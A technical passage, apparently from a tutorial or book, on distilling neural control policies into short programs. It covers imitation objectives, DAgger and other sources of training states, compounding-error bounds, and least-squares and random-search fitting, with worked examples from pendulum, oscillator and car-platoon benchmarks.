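For one important class of machines, the lemma gives a simple formula. Suppose that the dynamics are linear, s′ = As + Ba, and that each step costs sᵀWs + aᵀRa, where W penalizes distance from the target and R penalizes effort. The best controller is then linear, π(s) = −Ks, and its total future cost from state s is sᵀMs for some matrix M. (Control textbooks usually call this matrix P.)

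If the machine takes action a once and the oracle makes every later decision, the total cost is

sᵀWs + aᵀRa + (As + Ba)ᵀM(As + Ba)

This is a quadratic function of a, and its quadratic part is aᵀ(R + BᵀMB)a. Because the oracle is optimal, the minimum lies at a = π(s) and equals sᵀMs. A quadratic function exceeds its minimum by exactly its quadratic part, evaluated at the distance from the minimum. With eₜ = P(sₜ) − π(sₜ), summing over the program's run gives

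cost of P − cost of π = Σₜ eₜᵀ (R + BᵀMB) eₜ

provided that the program eventually brings the state to zero.

The formula holds in a one-dimensional case where s′ = s + a and the cost per step is s² + a². The oracle is the optimal controller, about −0.618s, M is about 1.618, and the weight R + BᵀMB is about 2.618. Starting from s = 1, the program −0.5s has a total cost of 1.6667, which is 0.0486 more than the oracle's. The program's action differs from the oracle's by 0.118s, and the squares of the program's states (1, 0.5, 0.25, …) sum to 1.333. The formula gives 2.618 × 0.118² × 1.333, which is also 0.0486. Summing over the oracle's states instead would give 0.0427, which is too low.

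With one action, the weight is a constant, so plain squared error over the states the program visits ranks programs exactly as their true costs do. With several actions, the weight matrix puts errors in different units on a common scale and accounts for errors that cancel. For example, if two identical motors turn the same shaft, pushing one 0.1 too hard and the other 0.1 too little leaves the motion unchanged, so these errors affect the cost only through R.

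A truly linear machine with a quadratic cost doesn't need a network, because −Ks is already a short program. The formula is useful for machines that are nearly linear around their target, where a linearized model gives an approximate M and therefore sensible weights for the errors.

### When the oracle is not optimal

The derivation relies on the oracle's optimality to put the minimum at the oracle's action. Training only approximates the optimum. If a linear oracle is suboptimal, the cost of an error e in state s becomes

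eᵀ(R + BᵀMB)e + g(s)ᵀe

where M now describes the oracle's own future cost and g(s) is the slope of the total cost at the oracle's action. For small errors the slope term dominates, and it can be negative.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the oracle returns −0.9s, which is too strong a correction. In every state, the programs −0.8s and −1.0s are equally far from the oracle, so squared error rates them equally. Starting from s = 1, however, the total cost is 1.83 for the oracle, 1.71 for the first program and 2.00 for the second. The lemma is still exact, so an objective based on V and Q would favor the first program. Selecting programs by their return would also favor it, which is how some of Garrido-Merchán's programs outperformed their teachers.

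A slope can appear even with an optimal oracle if the action is at a motor's limit. When more torque would help but none is available, falling slightly short reduces performance in proportion to the error, not its square. Squared error therefore understates how much small shortfalls hurt performance in the states where the machine needs full power.

No imitation objective can give a program a property that its oracle lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that balanced a pole on a cart with a perfect score, but neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable, which in control engineering means always returning to the target. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They obtained a stable tree by instead imitating a controller from classical control theory that is guaranteed to be stable near the target.

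### Matching slopes as well as actions

The distances so far compare actions only in the recorded states, which can be too similar to determine the parameters. Suppose that every recorded rollout of the pendulum lies on the line ω = −2η, where the rod returns smoothly to upright. On this line, −12.05η − 5.87ω gives the same actions as −0.31η, so a search that compares only actions can't choose between them. But the second formula is useless, because it lets the rod fall from almost any state off the line. For small angles and without friction, the angular acceleration depends only on the angle and the torque. It is 4η on the line, so with −0.31η in control it is 4η in every state, which makes the angle of a falling rod grow more than sevenfold each second.

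The derivatives expose the difference. The derivative of an action with respect to the state shows how the controller would respond to a small push. For the two formulas it is (−12.05, −5.87) and (−0.31, 0). Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add derivatives to the objective:

(1/(p + 1)) · Σⱼ maxₜ ‖∂ʲ(P − π)(sₜ)‖, for j = 0, …, p

Here ∂ʲ is the j-th derivative with respect to the state, and the sₜ are states from the oracle's run. With p = 0 the distance is the largest difference between actions, and with p = 1 it also includes differences between gains. For a linear sketch the gains are the parameters, so the extra term pulls θ directly toward the network's local sensitivities.

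Whether derivatives are necessary depends on how well the oracle's closed loop withstands disturbances. Suppose that an error of size x in the actions moves the trajectory by at most a multiple of x^ν. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that when ν is greater than 1, the program's run stays close to the oracle's if their actions match closely enough along the oracle's run. Matching first derivatives as well extends the guarantee to ν above 1/2, and adding second derivatives extends it to ν above 1/3. The guarantee for matching actions alone excludes even stable linear closed loops, which have ν = 1. In their tests on an artificial ten-dimensional system with adjustable ν, performance got worse near these thresholds.

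They also trained imitators to control simulated walking robots, using only recordings of the expert. When the objective included first derivatives, these imitators performed nearly as well as, or better than, those trained by DAgger with the ordinary objective. The derivatives can be estimated without access to the network's weights by making small changes to the input. These estimates worked about as well and took roughly one extra query per state variable.

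The imitators in these experiments were networks larger than the experts, so the results don't show how well the method works for a short program. A formula with few parameters may only be able to match the slopes by making its actions less accurate. The clipped oracle has a slope of −5 in the middle and 0 at the sides, and a single linear formula has only one slope, so it can't match both. With a weak sketch, the derivative term should get a small weight or be added only once the program has guards.

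### Worst-case error over a region

The strictest objective limits the error everywhere in a region around the oracle's run:

maxₜ sup ‖π(sₜ + δ) − P(sₜ + δ)‖, over all δ no larger than r

If the oracle's closed loop is stable in the sense above and this quantity is small enough, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the program's run stays within r of the oracle's. An average can't give this guarantee, because it can be small even when the error is large in a small part of the region. The supremum is hard to compute, though. Testing points gives only a lower bound, and the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The derivative objective is a practical substitute, because two functions that agree in value and slope at a point stay close near it.

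Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, compromise between the average and the worst case. For each recorded state, they consider every probability distribution whose root-mean-square distance from that state is at most some radius, and they minimize the expected error under the worst of these distributions. Distant states can still influence the objective, but the distributions can give them only a small probability. The radius accounts for gusts, modeling errors and the program's own mistakes. If there are none, it shrinks to zero, which leaves Pfrommer and colleagues' objective. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan assume that the expert's actions and derivatives are known only along its own run, so they extrapolate to nearby states. This isn't necessary with a neural oracle, which can be queried anywhere.

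### The penalty for unsafe states

All of these objectives treat the oracle as a model to follow, even where it leads the machine into danger. Zhu and colleagues change the score in those states. In the version without squaring, each step of a rollout contributes

- −‖P(s) − π(s)‖ if s is safe
- −MAX if s is unsafe

where MAX is a large constant, and the search maximizes the total. The penalty doesn't depend on what the program does in the unsafe state. It depends on having arrived there, so the search can avoid it only by changing the actions that came before. It also grows with the time spent in unsafe states.

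MAX determines how much imitation the search will give up for safety. If a program's torque differs from the oracle's by 0.1 on average, the distances add up to 500 over a rollout of 5,000 steps. With MAX set to 1,000, the search would accept tripling the average difference to avoid a single unsafe step. The choice of MAX hardly matters with a good oracle, because a program that imitates it closely rarely incurs the penalty. If the oracle often enters unsafe states, however, reducing the distance tends to increase the penalty.

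This conflict appears in Oscillator, an 18-variable benchmark in which a 16th-order filter smooths the signal from a two-variable oscillator. The filter's output must stay below a threshold. With the network alone, the output violated this limit 371 times in 1,000 simulated runs and often stayed close to it. With the shield in place, the program overrode the network 93,703 times, in about 1.9% of decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The other 26%, or roughly 24,000, were unnecessary.

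They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the penalty. Because the network made so many unsafe decisions, the search gave more weight to safety than to proximity. The resulting program differs from the network even where the network is safe, and its invariant excludes some states that the network could have passed through without harm. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the synthesis with a smaller MAX would test it. Frequent interventions alone aren't evidence of this problem. In the eight-car platoon, the program intervened 1,080 times although the unshielded network had failed only 40 times, but every intervention took place in an unsafe state. The network repeated its mistake on the next step, so the program had to correct it again.

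### Which objective for which purpose

For a program that replaces the network, the distance should measure lost return. V(s) − Q(s, P(s)) does this exactly on the states the program visits, so it is the best choice when the engineer has a Q-function or can run enough rollouts to estimate one. For a single continuous action and a well-trained network, squared error is a reasonable substitute that takes little computation. With several actions, a linearized model can supply the weights for their errors. A derivative term is worth adding if the recorded states all lie close to a few paths.

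A fallback program needs the unsafe-state penalty, because a program that copied the network's dangerous actions would not protect the system from them. Matching the network closely matters less deep inside the safe region, where the network stays in control. The Oscillator result suggests starting with a moderate MAX and raising it only if the safety proof fails. The engineer can then check what share of the interventions were necessary, as Zhu and colleagues did.

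The penalty is a mistake when the program is meant to explain the network, because it would make the program safer than the network and hide the faults that a reader most needs to find. Weighting errors by their effect on performance has a similar drawback, since it allows the program to misrepresent the network wherever that effect is small. A plain distance or mismatch count over the states that the network visits is more faithful. If readers will interpret a coefficient as the network's sensitivity to a variable, the objective should include first derivatives, because matching actions alone can produce the right torque with the wrong gains. The largest error, and the state in which it occurs, should be reported along with the average.

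## Choosing the states on which they are compared

Whatever the distance, the states on which the search measures it determine where the program fits well.

### Four sources of states

The simplest source of states is a grid. The engineer picks k values of each state variable and queries the oracle at every combination, without running the simulator. For the pendulum, 100 angles and 100 velocities take 10,000 queries. For the eight-car platoon, which has sixteen variables, ten values of each would take 10¹⁶ queries, or more than three centuries at a million per second. A uniform random sample can be any size, but like a grid it weights regions of the state space by their volume rather than by how often the system visits them. If the sample covers the pendulum's whole safe region of ±90°, only about 5% of the points lie in the ±20° region where rollouts begin. Random sampling poses a further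 problem for programs that read a history, because five engine-speed readings drawn at random form a sequence that no car would produce.

The oracle's own rollouts give more realistic states. The engineer runs the oracle from several initial states and records each state with the action taken there. Fitting a controller only to such a record is known as *behavior cloning*. This record is limited because it contains so few mistakes. Verma and colleagues give the example of a candidate program that steers into a wall. The oracle never does this, so its laps contain no examples of how to act just before hitting a wall.

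Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Run the oracle and record the states and actions.
2. Find the program that best imitates the oracle on everything recorded so far.
3. Run that program, and query the oracle for its action in every state the program reached.
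4. Add these states and the oracle's actions to the record, and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the program that did best in validation.

In step 3 the program controls the machine, and the oracle's outputs serve only as labels. Verma and colleagues do the same with one lap per round and call it *input augmentation*. Without input augmentation, their search found no program that could finish a lap.

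Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. The controller was an affine function of the pixels in a small image, and a human supplied the steering labels. Training on more of the human's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, using one lap of about 1,000 states per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it.

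To update θ, Zhu and colleagues run two slightly different versions of the program, query the oracle in every state that either version visits, and move θ toward the version with the better score. They collect new rollouts for each update instead of keeping a dataset.

The table shows what each source requires when a batch has m rollouts of T steps. The last column uses m = 10, T = 500, 100 grid values for each of two variables, ten DAgger rounds (including the oracle's own) and 1,000 updates with fresh rollouts.

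| Source | Rollouts | Oracle queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, n variables | 0 | kⁿ | 10,000 queries |
| Oracle's rollouts | m | mT | 10 rollouts, 5,000 queries |
| DAgger, N rounds | Nm | NmT | 100 rollouts, 50,000 queries |
| Fresh rollouts, U updates | 2Um | 2UmT | 20,000 rollouts, 10 million queries |

With the first three sources, the optimizer can try any number of values of θ on the stored states without another simulation or query. Fresh rollouts are practical because a small network computes its outputs quickly. Even so, synthesis took between 41 and 168 seconds on each of Zhu and colleagues' seven simplest benchmarks, and oracle queries took up most of that time.

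### How errors compound

A program that makes a small error reaches a state slightly off the oracle's path. If the recorded states include none near it, the next error may be larger. The classical theory quantifies this *compounding error* for actions that are either right or wrong.

Suppose that a rollout has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the program disagrees with the oracle in a share ε of the states on the oracle's rollouts. The chance that the program leaves the oracle's path at any point is then at most Tε. A run that has left the path can cost at most T more than the oracle's, so the expected extra cost is at most

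T²ε

Ross and colleagues note that there are problems in which the loss really does grow this way.

If ε instead measures disagreement in the states that the program itself visits, the performance difference lemma gives a better bound. Let u be the largest increase in future cost that one wrong action can cause when the oracle makes every later decision. The program makes about Tε wrong decisions per run, so the extra cost is at most

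uTε

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the quadratic bound is 100. If the oracle can recover from any mistake with a loss of 5, the linear bound is 0.5. The improvement depends on this ability to recover. Beside a cliff, one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger's guarantee has the linear form, but ε becomes the lowest average error that any program in the sketch can reach on the aggregated states, so extra rounds can't make up for a weak sketch. The proof also assumes that the error is strongly convex. Squared error can be strongly convex for an affine formula, but it generally isn't once the search has to choose guards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such bounds don't guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues do prove a version for a few rollouts per round, but it requires a number of rounds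 that grows with u²T², far more than the twenty they ran.

The guarantee applies to the best program in the sequence, which may not be the last. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives an example with a network that keeps a simulated plasma stable. Over 60 initial conditions, the median energy left at the end was 0.0340 after one round of DAgger and 0.0427 after two, where lower is better. The ranges reported with these medians overlap heavily, so the second round may not have made the network worse, but it didn't improve it.

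### Continuous actions

These bounds are almost useless for a torque or a steering angle. The formula −12.05η − 5.87ω will differ at least slightly from the network's output in nearly every state, so ε is close to 1. More data doesn't help. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can reduce its average error on a smooth function to 1/n with n samples without matching the function exactly anywhere. For continuous actions, the quality of the imitation depends on how the machine responds to small errors.

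One might expect no trouble from a stable machine, one in which the effect of any small push dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove otherwise. They construct problems in which the machine is stable both on its own and under the oracle's control, and the oracle is smooth and deterministic. A learner sees only the oracle's rollouts and doesn't know the equations of motion. If it must return a smooth, deterministic rule that reads only the current state, then on some problem in the family its loss in operation is at least proportional to

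1.05ᴴ × (the error achievable on the oracle's states)

up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

The core of the proof is a pair of two-variable machines. With one choice of constants, and actions a₁ and a₂ that add directly to the next state, they are:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + a₁ | −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + a₁ |
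| Next x₂ | −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + a₂ | 0.6x₂ + a₂ |
| Oracle's a₁ | −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ | 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ |
| Oracle's a₂ | 0.3x₁ | 0 |

At each step, both oracles set x₁ to zero and multiply x₂ by 0.6. If every recorded rollout starts with x₁ = 0, the two records are identical, with a₁ = −0.3x₂ and a₂ = 0 throughout. A program that matches them has the form a₁ = kx₁ − 0.3x₂, but the data don't determine k. Each step multiplies any later error in x₁ by 1.2 + k on machine A and by k − 0.95 on machine B. The error shrinks on A only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on B only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, multiplies the error by 1.075 per step (with alternating sign on B), which makes it more than a thousand times larger after 100 steps.

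Each machine would settle down without control. On machine A, x₁ and x₂ restrain each other, and copying the oracle's action −0.3x₂ removes part of that restraint. In the full proof, the initial error in x₁ comes from a different region of the state space, where the oracle follows a nonlinear function that no finite dataset determines exactly. A short program has errors to amplify from the first step even without such a region, because its sketch prevents it from matching the network.

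The theorem covers affine and polynomial programs because they are smooth and deterministic. It doesn't cover programs with guards, whose output may jump at a boundary, or PID formulas, which read past states. Being exempt helps little, though, because another theorem in the paper shows that when a machine is unstable on its own, the error can double at every step whatever rule the learner returns, even one with memory. The proof of that theorem needs many state variables (at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps), so it doesn't strictly apply to a pendulum.

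The theorems don't show that program synthesis fails, because the engineer usually has more information than the learner in the proofs. One query to the oracle at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 returns a₁ = −1.2 on machine A and 0.95 on machine B, which settles the question. Simchowitz and colleagues also point out that a learner who knew the equations could restrict the search to programs that stabilize the machine. If the closed loop is stable, with pushes shrinking by a factor ρ per step, the extra cost is at most

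C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ) × (the total error on the oracle's states)

where L is the largest rate at which the program's action changes with the state, and C allows for a temporary increase before the push dies away. The multiplier doesn't grow with the horizon. An inductive invariant isn't enough to give this bound, since it keeps the machine inside a set without showing that nearby runs converge. The results apply with full force to an engineer who fits a program to a log of the network's runs and never simulates the program.

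### Adding noise to the oracle's runs

The same paper proves that, with behavior cloning, the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon if the oracle's closed loop is stable and its states are spread out smoothly enough, with no gaps like the missing values of x₁. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), shows how to produce such a spread. Some of the oracle's rollouts run normally. In the others, the simulator adds random noise to each action before executing it, but the recorded action is the one the oracle chose. The program is then fitted to both sets of rollouts.

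This works because the program's errors affect the machine in the same way as the noise, through its actions. The noise therefore pushes the machine furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive to errors, and the oracle's answers show how to return. Directions in which the noise can't push the machine don't matter, because the program's errors can't push it that way either.

Clean rollouts are also necessary, because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues construct two oracles that can be distinguished with one clean rollout but almost never with noisy ones. An imitator trained only on noisy rollouts keeps some error no matter how many it gets.

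They conclude that near-optimal imitation does not, in theory, require repeated rounds of queries. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as the iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable, and DAgger could do worse because its early controllers produced poor rollouts. But the conclusion depends on the imitator following the oracle closely enough to need only nearby states, which is doubtful for a short program. A large network can follow the oracle that closely, but a formula with three parameters often can't. Noise is a good way to improve DAgger's first round, but I would keep the later rounds unless the program's own states turn out to lie within the noisy data.

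Much of the interest in avoiding DAgger comes from work on robots with human teachers. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that frequent switches between the robot's actions and the expert's make the system oscillate, so it is hard for a person to give good corrections. A neural oracle in a simulator doesn't have this difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also study *action chunking*, in which the controller reads the state once and then carries out several actions without reading it again. They prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the machine is stable on its own. This result doesn't apply to the pendulum, which needs feedback to stay upright.

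### When the states depend on the parameters

On a fixed dataset, changing θ changes the program's actions but not the states where they are compared with the oracle's. With fresh rollouts, it also changes the states, so the score can improve either because the program agrees with the oracle more closely or because it reaches states where agreement is easy.

For the one-dimensional machine s′ = s + a with an oracle that returns −0.5s, the programs −0.4s and −0.6s both differ from the oracle by 0.1|s| in every state, so they tie on any fixed dataset. In their own rollouts from s = 1, −0.4s multiplies the state by 0.6 at each step and has a total absolute error of 0.25, while −0.6s multiplies it by 0.4 and has a total of 0.17. The second total is lower only because the state approaches zero faster, and at zero every linear formula agrees with the oracle.

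This effect can be useful if the objective measures lost return, because a program should then score better for avoiding states where its errors would increase that loss most. It becomes a problem when the controllers agree easily in states where performance is poor. For example, a car far off the road may need full steering lock, and once the simulator clips both controllers' commands to that limit, they agree perfectly. Zhu and colleagues' penalty prevents this problem only in states that the engineer has declared unsafe.

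A simulator that ends each rollout at a crash creates a worse incentive. The search can reduce the total error by choosing programs that crash early, because a program that crashes after 10 steps accumulates only 10 errors, compared with 1,000 for one that drives for 1,000 steps. Averaging over the steps doesn't fully solve this, because the first few steps may be the easiest to imitate. It is safer to continue every rollout to a fixed length, or to assign the maximum error to every step after the crash.

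The states' dependence on θ also makes the optimization harder. Ross and colleagues observe that minimizing error over the program's own states is a non-convex problem even if the error in each state is convex. DAgger holds the states fixed while it fits the parameters and updates the states afterwards, so each fit remains an ordinary regression.

The drawback is that the dataset contains the states that each earlier program visited. Early programs are often bad, and the final one may never go where they went. A large network can fit these states and still fit the others almost as well, but an affine formula that fits them better will fit the others worse. One remedy, from Ross and colleagues, is to let the oracle take some of the actions in the early rounds. In the Mario game, letting it act with a probability that halved each round increased the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, out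 of about 4,250. They suspect that without the oracle's actions, the dataset had too many states in which Mario was stuck in one place. Another option is to give data from old rounds less weight.

Mixed control also suits a program that will serve as a shield. Such a program takes over in states the network has brought the machine to, and some of those states may never occur in rollouts that the program controls from the start.

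For a program that replaces the network, a sensible order is to start with clean and noisy oracle rollouts, add the program's own states over several rounds, and then make the final adjustment of θ on fresh rollouts. This saves most of the queries in the table above, because fresh rollouts, which need the most queries, are used only once θ is close to its final value. Grids are worthwhile for two or three variables, mainly to check regions that the rollouts missed.

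### Initial states, rollout length and disturbances

The range of initial states can change the program even when the oracle and the sketch stay the same. When a proof fails, Zhu and colleagues halve the region around an uncovered initial state and fit again with rollouts from the smaller region. For the Duffing oscillator, this produced 0.39x − 1.41y first. The resulting invariant didn't cover the initial state (2.249, 2), and the search that started from there returned 0.88x − 2.34y, with both gains much larger. Each formula suits its own part of the region. (The worked example in a later section shows the sampling range deciding whether the program is stable at all.)

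Halving the width of an n-dimensional region divides its volume by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for the oscillator but 65,536 for the eight-car platoon. Repeated halving could therefore leave an enormous number of pieces to cover. This did not happen for the platoon because one program was enough.

Long rollouts contain many states that are nearly the same. If the pendulum settles after two seconds, the rod hardly moves in 96% of the states from a 50-second run. The neural policy and the program both output almost nothing in those states, so their average error can be small even if they differ before the pendulum settles. Many short rollouts from varied initial states give more information per query. The engineer still needs long rollouts for testing, because a slow drift may not show up in a short one.

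A small batch of rollouts can easily miss rare failures. In the four-car platoon, the network violated the safety condition in 8 of 1,000 simulated runs. If a candidate program fails equally rarely, a batch of ten rollouts has less than an 8% chance of containing a failure, so the unsafe-state penalty usually has no effect on the update. To sample dangerous states more often, the engineer can restart the simulator shortly before recorded failures or close to the unsafe region. This changes the state distribution, so the engineer should measure any reported fidelity on a separate sample drawn without oversampling.

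The rollouts should include disturbances such as wind if the machine will encounter them. Zhu and colleagues model disturbances as a bounded term d added to the rate of change, f(s, a) + d. Drawing a new random d at every step is a weak test, because independent gusts tend to cancel out. A constant push in one direction moves the machine much further, and a proof for bounded disturbances has to allow for it. Some rollouts should therefore hold d at its limit for many steps.

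### When the oracle's labels are unreliable

DAgger and fresh rollouts both query the oracle in states that its own policy would avoid. The network may have been trained on few such states, but it still outputs an action for each one, even if its training provides no basis for that action.

A network can do very badly in unfamiliar conditions. Verma and colleagues' racing networks crashed every time on four tracks outside their training, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometers, while the programs distilled from them finished on all four. The networks crashed even sooner when the simulator blanked two sensors at random with a probability of 50%. They drove 21 meters on one track and 71 on the other, while the programs drove 1,976 and 1,477 meters. But small changes can be harmless. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in a cart-and-pole benchmark by 0.15 meters, a large network trained on the original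 pole failed in only 3 of 1,000 runs.

Bad labels also weaken the theoretical guarantee, because the linear bound uTε is useful only if the oracle can recover from the program's mistakes at a small cost u. The engineer can test this by letting the program run for a while and then handing control to the oracle. The oracle's labels are worth imitating in states from which it recovers, but should get little or no weight in states from which it crashes. The engineer might train the network further from those crash states or replace it there with a classical controller.

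A less demanding check is to train several networks from different random seeds and compare their actions. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a related method that uses disagreement within an ensemble of learned policies to recognize unfamiliar states and request a human's help in them. If the networks serve as oracles, their disagreement could instead mark labels to discard, although networks trained the same way can make the same mistake. If a few bad labels remain, absolute error limits their influence better than squared error does.

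### Low training error, early crash

When a dataset is badly chosen, the typical failure is a program that imitates the oracle very well on that data but soon crashes when it runs. Simchowitz and colleagues produced this failure with a cloned network on their stable but difficult system. As training went on, the network's error on held-out oracle data fell, but it performed worse in its own rollouts. Anyone who watched only the validation error would have kept training and made the controller worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tested, because the system was stable and random errors didn't build up.

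Held-out data from the oracle can't reveal this problem, since it leaves out the same states as the training data. The test is to run the program in the simulator from new initial states, query the oracle along the way, and compare the error there with the error on the oracle's own rollouts. If the program performs poorly, the two errors suggest where to look:

| Error on the oracle's states | Error on the program's states | Likely cause |
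|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The data lack the states that the program reaches |
| Large | Large | The sketch is too weak, or the search stopped too early |
| Large | Small | The program has moved to states where agreement is easy |
| Small | Small | The remaining errors are costly, or the oracle performs poorly too |

Only the first of these calls for more of the program's own states.

Another useful test is to start the program and the oracle in the same state and plot the distance between their runs on a logarithmic scale. A curve that levels off means the errors stay bounded, while a rising straight line means they grow exponentially. The test runs should last as long as the program will have to work. At 5% growth per step, a difference of 0.001 is still only about 0.01 after 50 steps, but after 200 it would be about 17 if nothing limited the growth.

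## Finding the parameter values

The difficulty of finding θ depends mainly on whether the recorded states stay fixed while θ changes. On stored states, one matrix calculation gives the exact best fit for most of the templates described so far. With fresh rollouts or a penalty for unsafe states, finding θ requires trying different values and comparing their scores.

### Least squares on stored states

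As an earlier section noted, even a polynomial formula is linear in its parameters, so least squares can fit it exactly. Let X be a matrix with one row for each recorded state and one column for each term, and let y be the list of the oracle's actions. The program's actions are Xθ, the squared error is ‖Xθ − y‖², and its slope with respect to θ is 2Xᵀ(Xθ − y). Setting the slope to zero gives the *normal equations*:

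XᵀXθ = Xᵀy

For the pendulum these are two equations in two unknowns, where a is the network's torque and the sums run over the recorded states:

θ₁Ση² + θ₂Σηω = Σηa

θ₁Σηω + θ₂Σω² = Σωa

With a single term x, the solution is Σxa / Σx². For the clipped oracle, xa averages −0.493 and x² averages 0.333, which gives the gain of −1.48 quoted earlier.

Building XᵀX takes about Np² multiplications for N states and p parameters. A full quartic for the eight-car platoon has 4,845 coefficients, so 50,000 states require about 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a laptop can do in minutes. With fewer than 4,845 different states, the equations have many solutions.

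Several refinements from the previous sections keep the problem this easy. Weights on the states multiply the rows. The derivative of a polynomial is also linear in θ, so squared differences between slopes just add more rows. In a PID formula with an unknown target ε, ε multiplies the gains but contributes only a constant, (c₁ + 5c₂)ε. The engineer can add a constant column, fit its coefficient along with the three gains, and divide that coefficient by c₁ + 5c₂ to recover the target. In the first branch of the Aalborg program, for example, the constant is about 1.77 and c₁ + 5c₂ is 4.02, so the target is 0.44.

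The weights between actions do not affect the best parameter values if every action has its own parameters and uses the same terms. The weight matrix then cancels out of the normal equations, so fitting each action separately gives the best values. The weights matter when actions share parameters or a guard.

For a single action, minimizing the sum of absolute errors is a linear program rather than a least-squares problem, and standard solvers also solve it exactly. The solver minimizes the sum of extra variables uᵢ, one per state, subject to −uᵢ ≤ (Xθ − y)ᵢ ≤ uᵢ. With one shared u in place of the uᵢ, the same program minimizes the largest error.

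### Ridge and sparsity terms

In the earlier example with every recorded state on the line ω = −2η, the second column of X is −2 times the first, so every pair of gains with θ₁ − 2θ₂ = −0.31 fits equally well. *Ridge regression* makes the answer unique by adding λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, so that the equations become

(XᵀX + λI)θ = Xᵀy

For a very small λ, the solution is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data, which here gives about −0.06η + 0.12ω. This is a very poor controller because its second term pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving. The ridge term makes the calculation stable but doesn't supply the missing information, which has to come from more varied states.

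A large λ causes a different problem because it shrinks the gains. Take a machine with s′ = 1.2s + a and an oracle that returns −0.25s. The oracle multiplies the state by 0.95 at each step, so the state slowly approaches zero. If the ridge term reduces the gain by a fifth, to −0.20, the state never moves. It is therefore worth choosing λ by running the fitted programs in the simulator, since the two gains may have nearly the same error on held-out data.

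A sparsity penalty removes whole terms from the formula. *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (2024) describes the goal as finding the smallest number of candidate functions that still approximate the data accurately. Trying every subset takes too long for a large library of candidates, so a common shortcut is to fit all the coefficients, delete those below a threshold, refit the rest, and repeat until none falls below it. This approach comes from SINDy, a method that recovers equations of motion from recorded data. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) explains how to include the control input among the candidate terms, so an engineer without a simulator could use the same regression to build a model for generating rollouts.

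*SINDy-RL* (2024) applies this shortcut, with a ridge term, to neural policies. It generates training runs from a learned model of the machine, with the network in control and Gaussian noise added, and fits an ensemble of sparse cubic polynomials to the network's actions. The resulting policy has at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters. The fit had trouble with a very thin region where the network applied no control, because the region acted as a discontinuity, which low-degree polynomials approximate poorly. A guard might help with this problem, but removing terms can't.

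Both penalties depend on units. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the pendulum's first gain in radians but delete it in degrees, so the engineer should scale the columns first.

### Random search, line by line

Least squares fails once the score depends on where the program takes the machine. Zhu and colleagues score each θ on fresh rollouts, with a large penalty for unsafe states, and have no formula for the best value. Their search works like this:

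```
θ ← 0
repeat
    draw a random direction δ from a standard Gaussian
    d₁ ← score of the program with θ + νδ, on its own rollouts
    d₂ ← score of the program with θ − νδ, on its own rollouts
    θ ← θ + α · (d₁ − d₂)/ν · δ
until θ stops changing
```

The first line starts with a program that does nothing. The direction δ has one random number for each parameter, and ν is a small positive number that sets how far the two trial programs are from the current one. Each score adds up the (negative) distances from the oracle's actions and the penalties over a batch of rollouts. If the first trial scores higher, θ moves along δ. If the second does, the difference is negative and θ moves the opposite way. The step size α determines how far. (A later section works through one update with numbers.)

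Most individual directions are poor guesses at the best direction, but they average out to it. For small ν, the difference d₁ − d₂ is about 2ν times the slope of the score along δ, so the update is about

2α · δδᵀ∇d

where ∇d is the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The average of δδᵀ over many draws is the identity matrix. On average, therefore, θ moves along the gradient, and α absorbs the factor of 2.

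For larger ν, the update follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average score of all programs at Gaussian distances around θ:

d_ν(θ) = E[d(θ + νδ)]

Smoothing matters because the unsafe-state penalty jumps abruptly. Suppose a program incurs a penalty of 1,000 when a parameter θ passes some critical value, and none before. The raw score has no slope on either side of this value, so its derivative doesn't indicate that the jump is near. The smoothed penalty is about 1.3 when θ is 3ν short of the critical value and about 159 when it is ν short. The search therefore starts to turn away before θ reaches the critical value, and a larger ν makes it turn away earlier.

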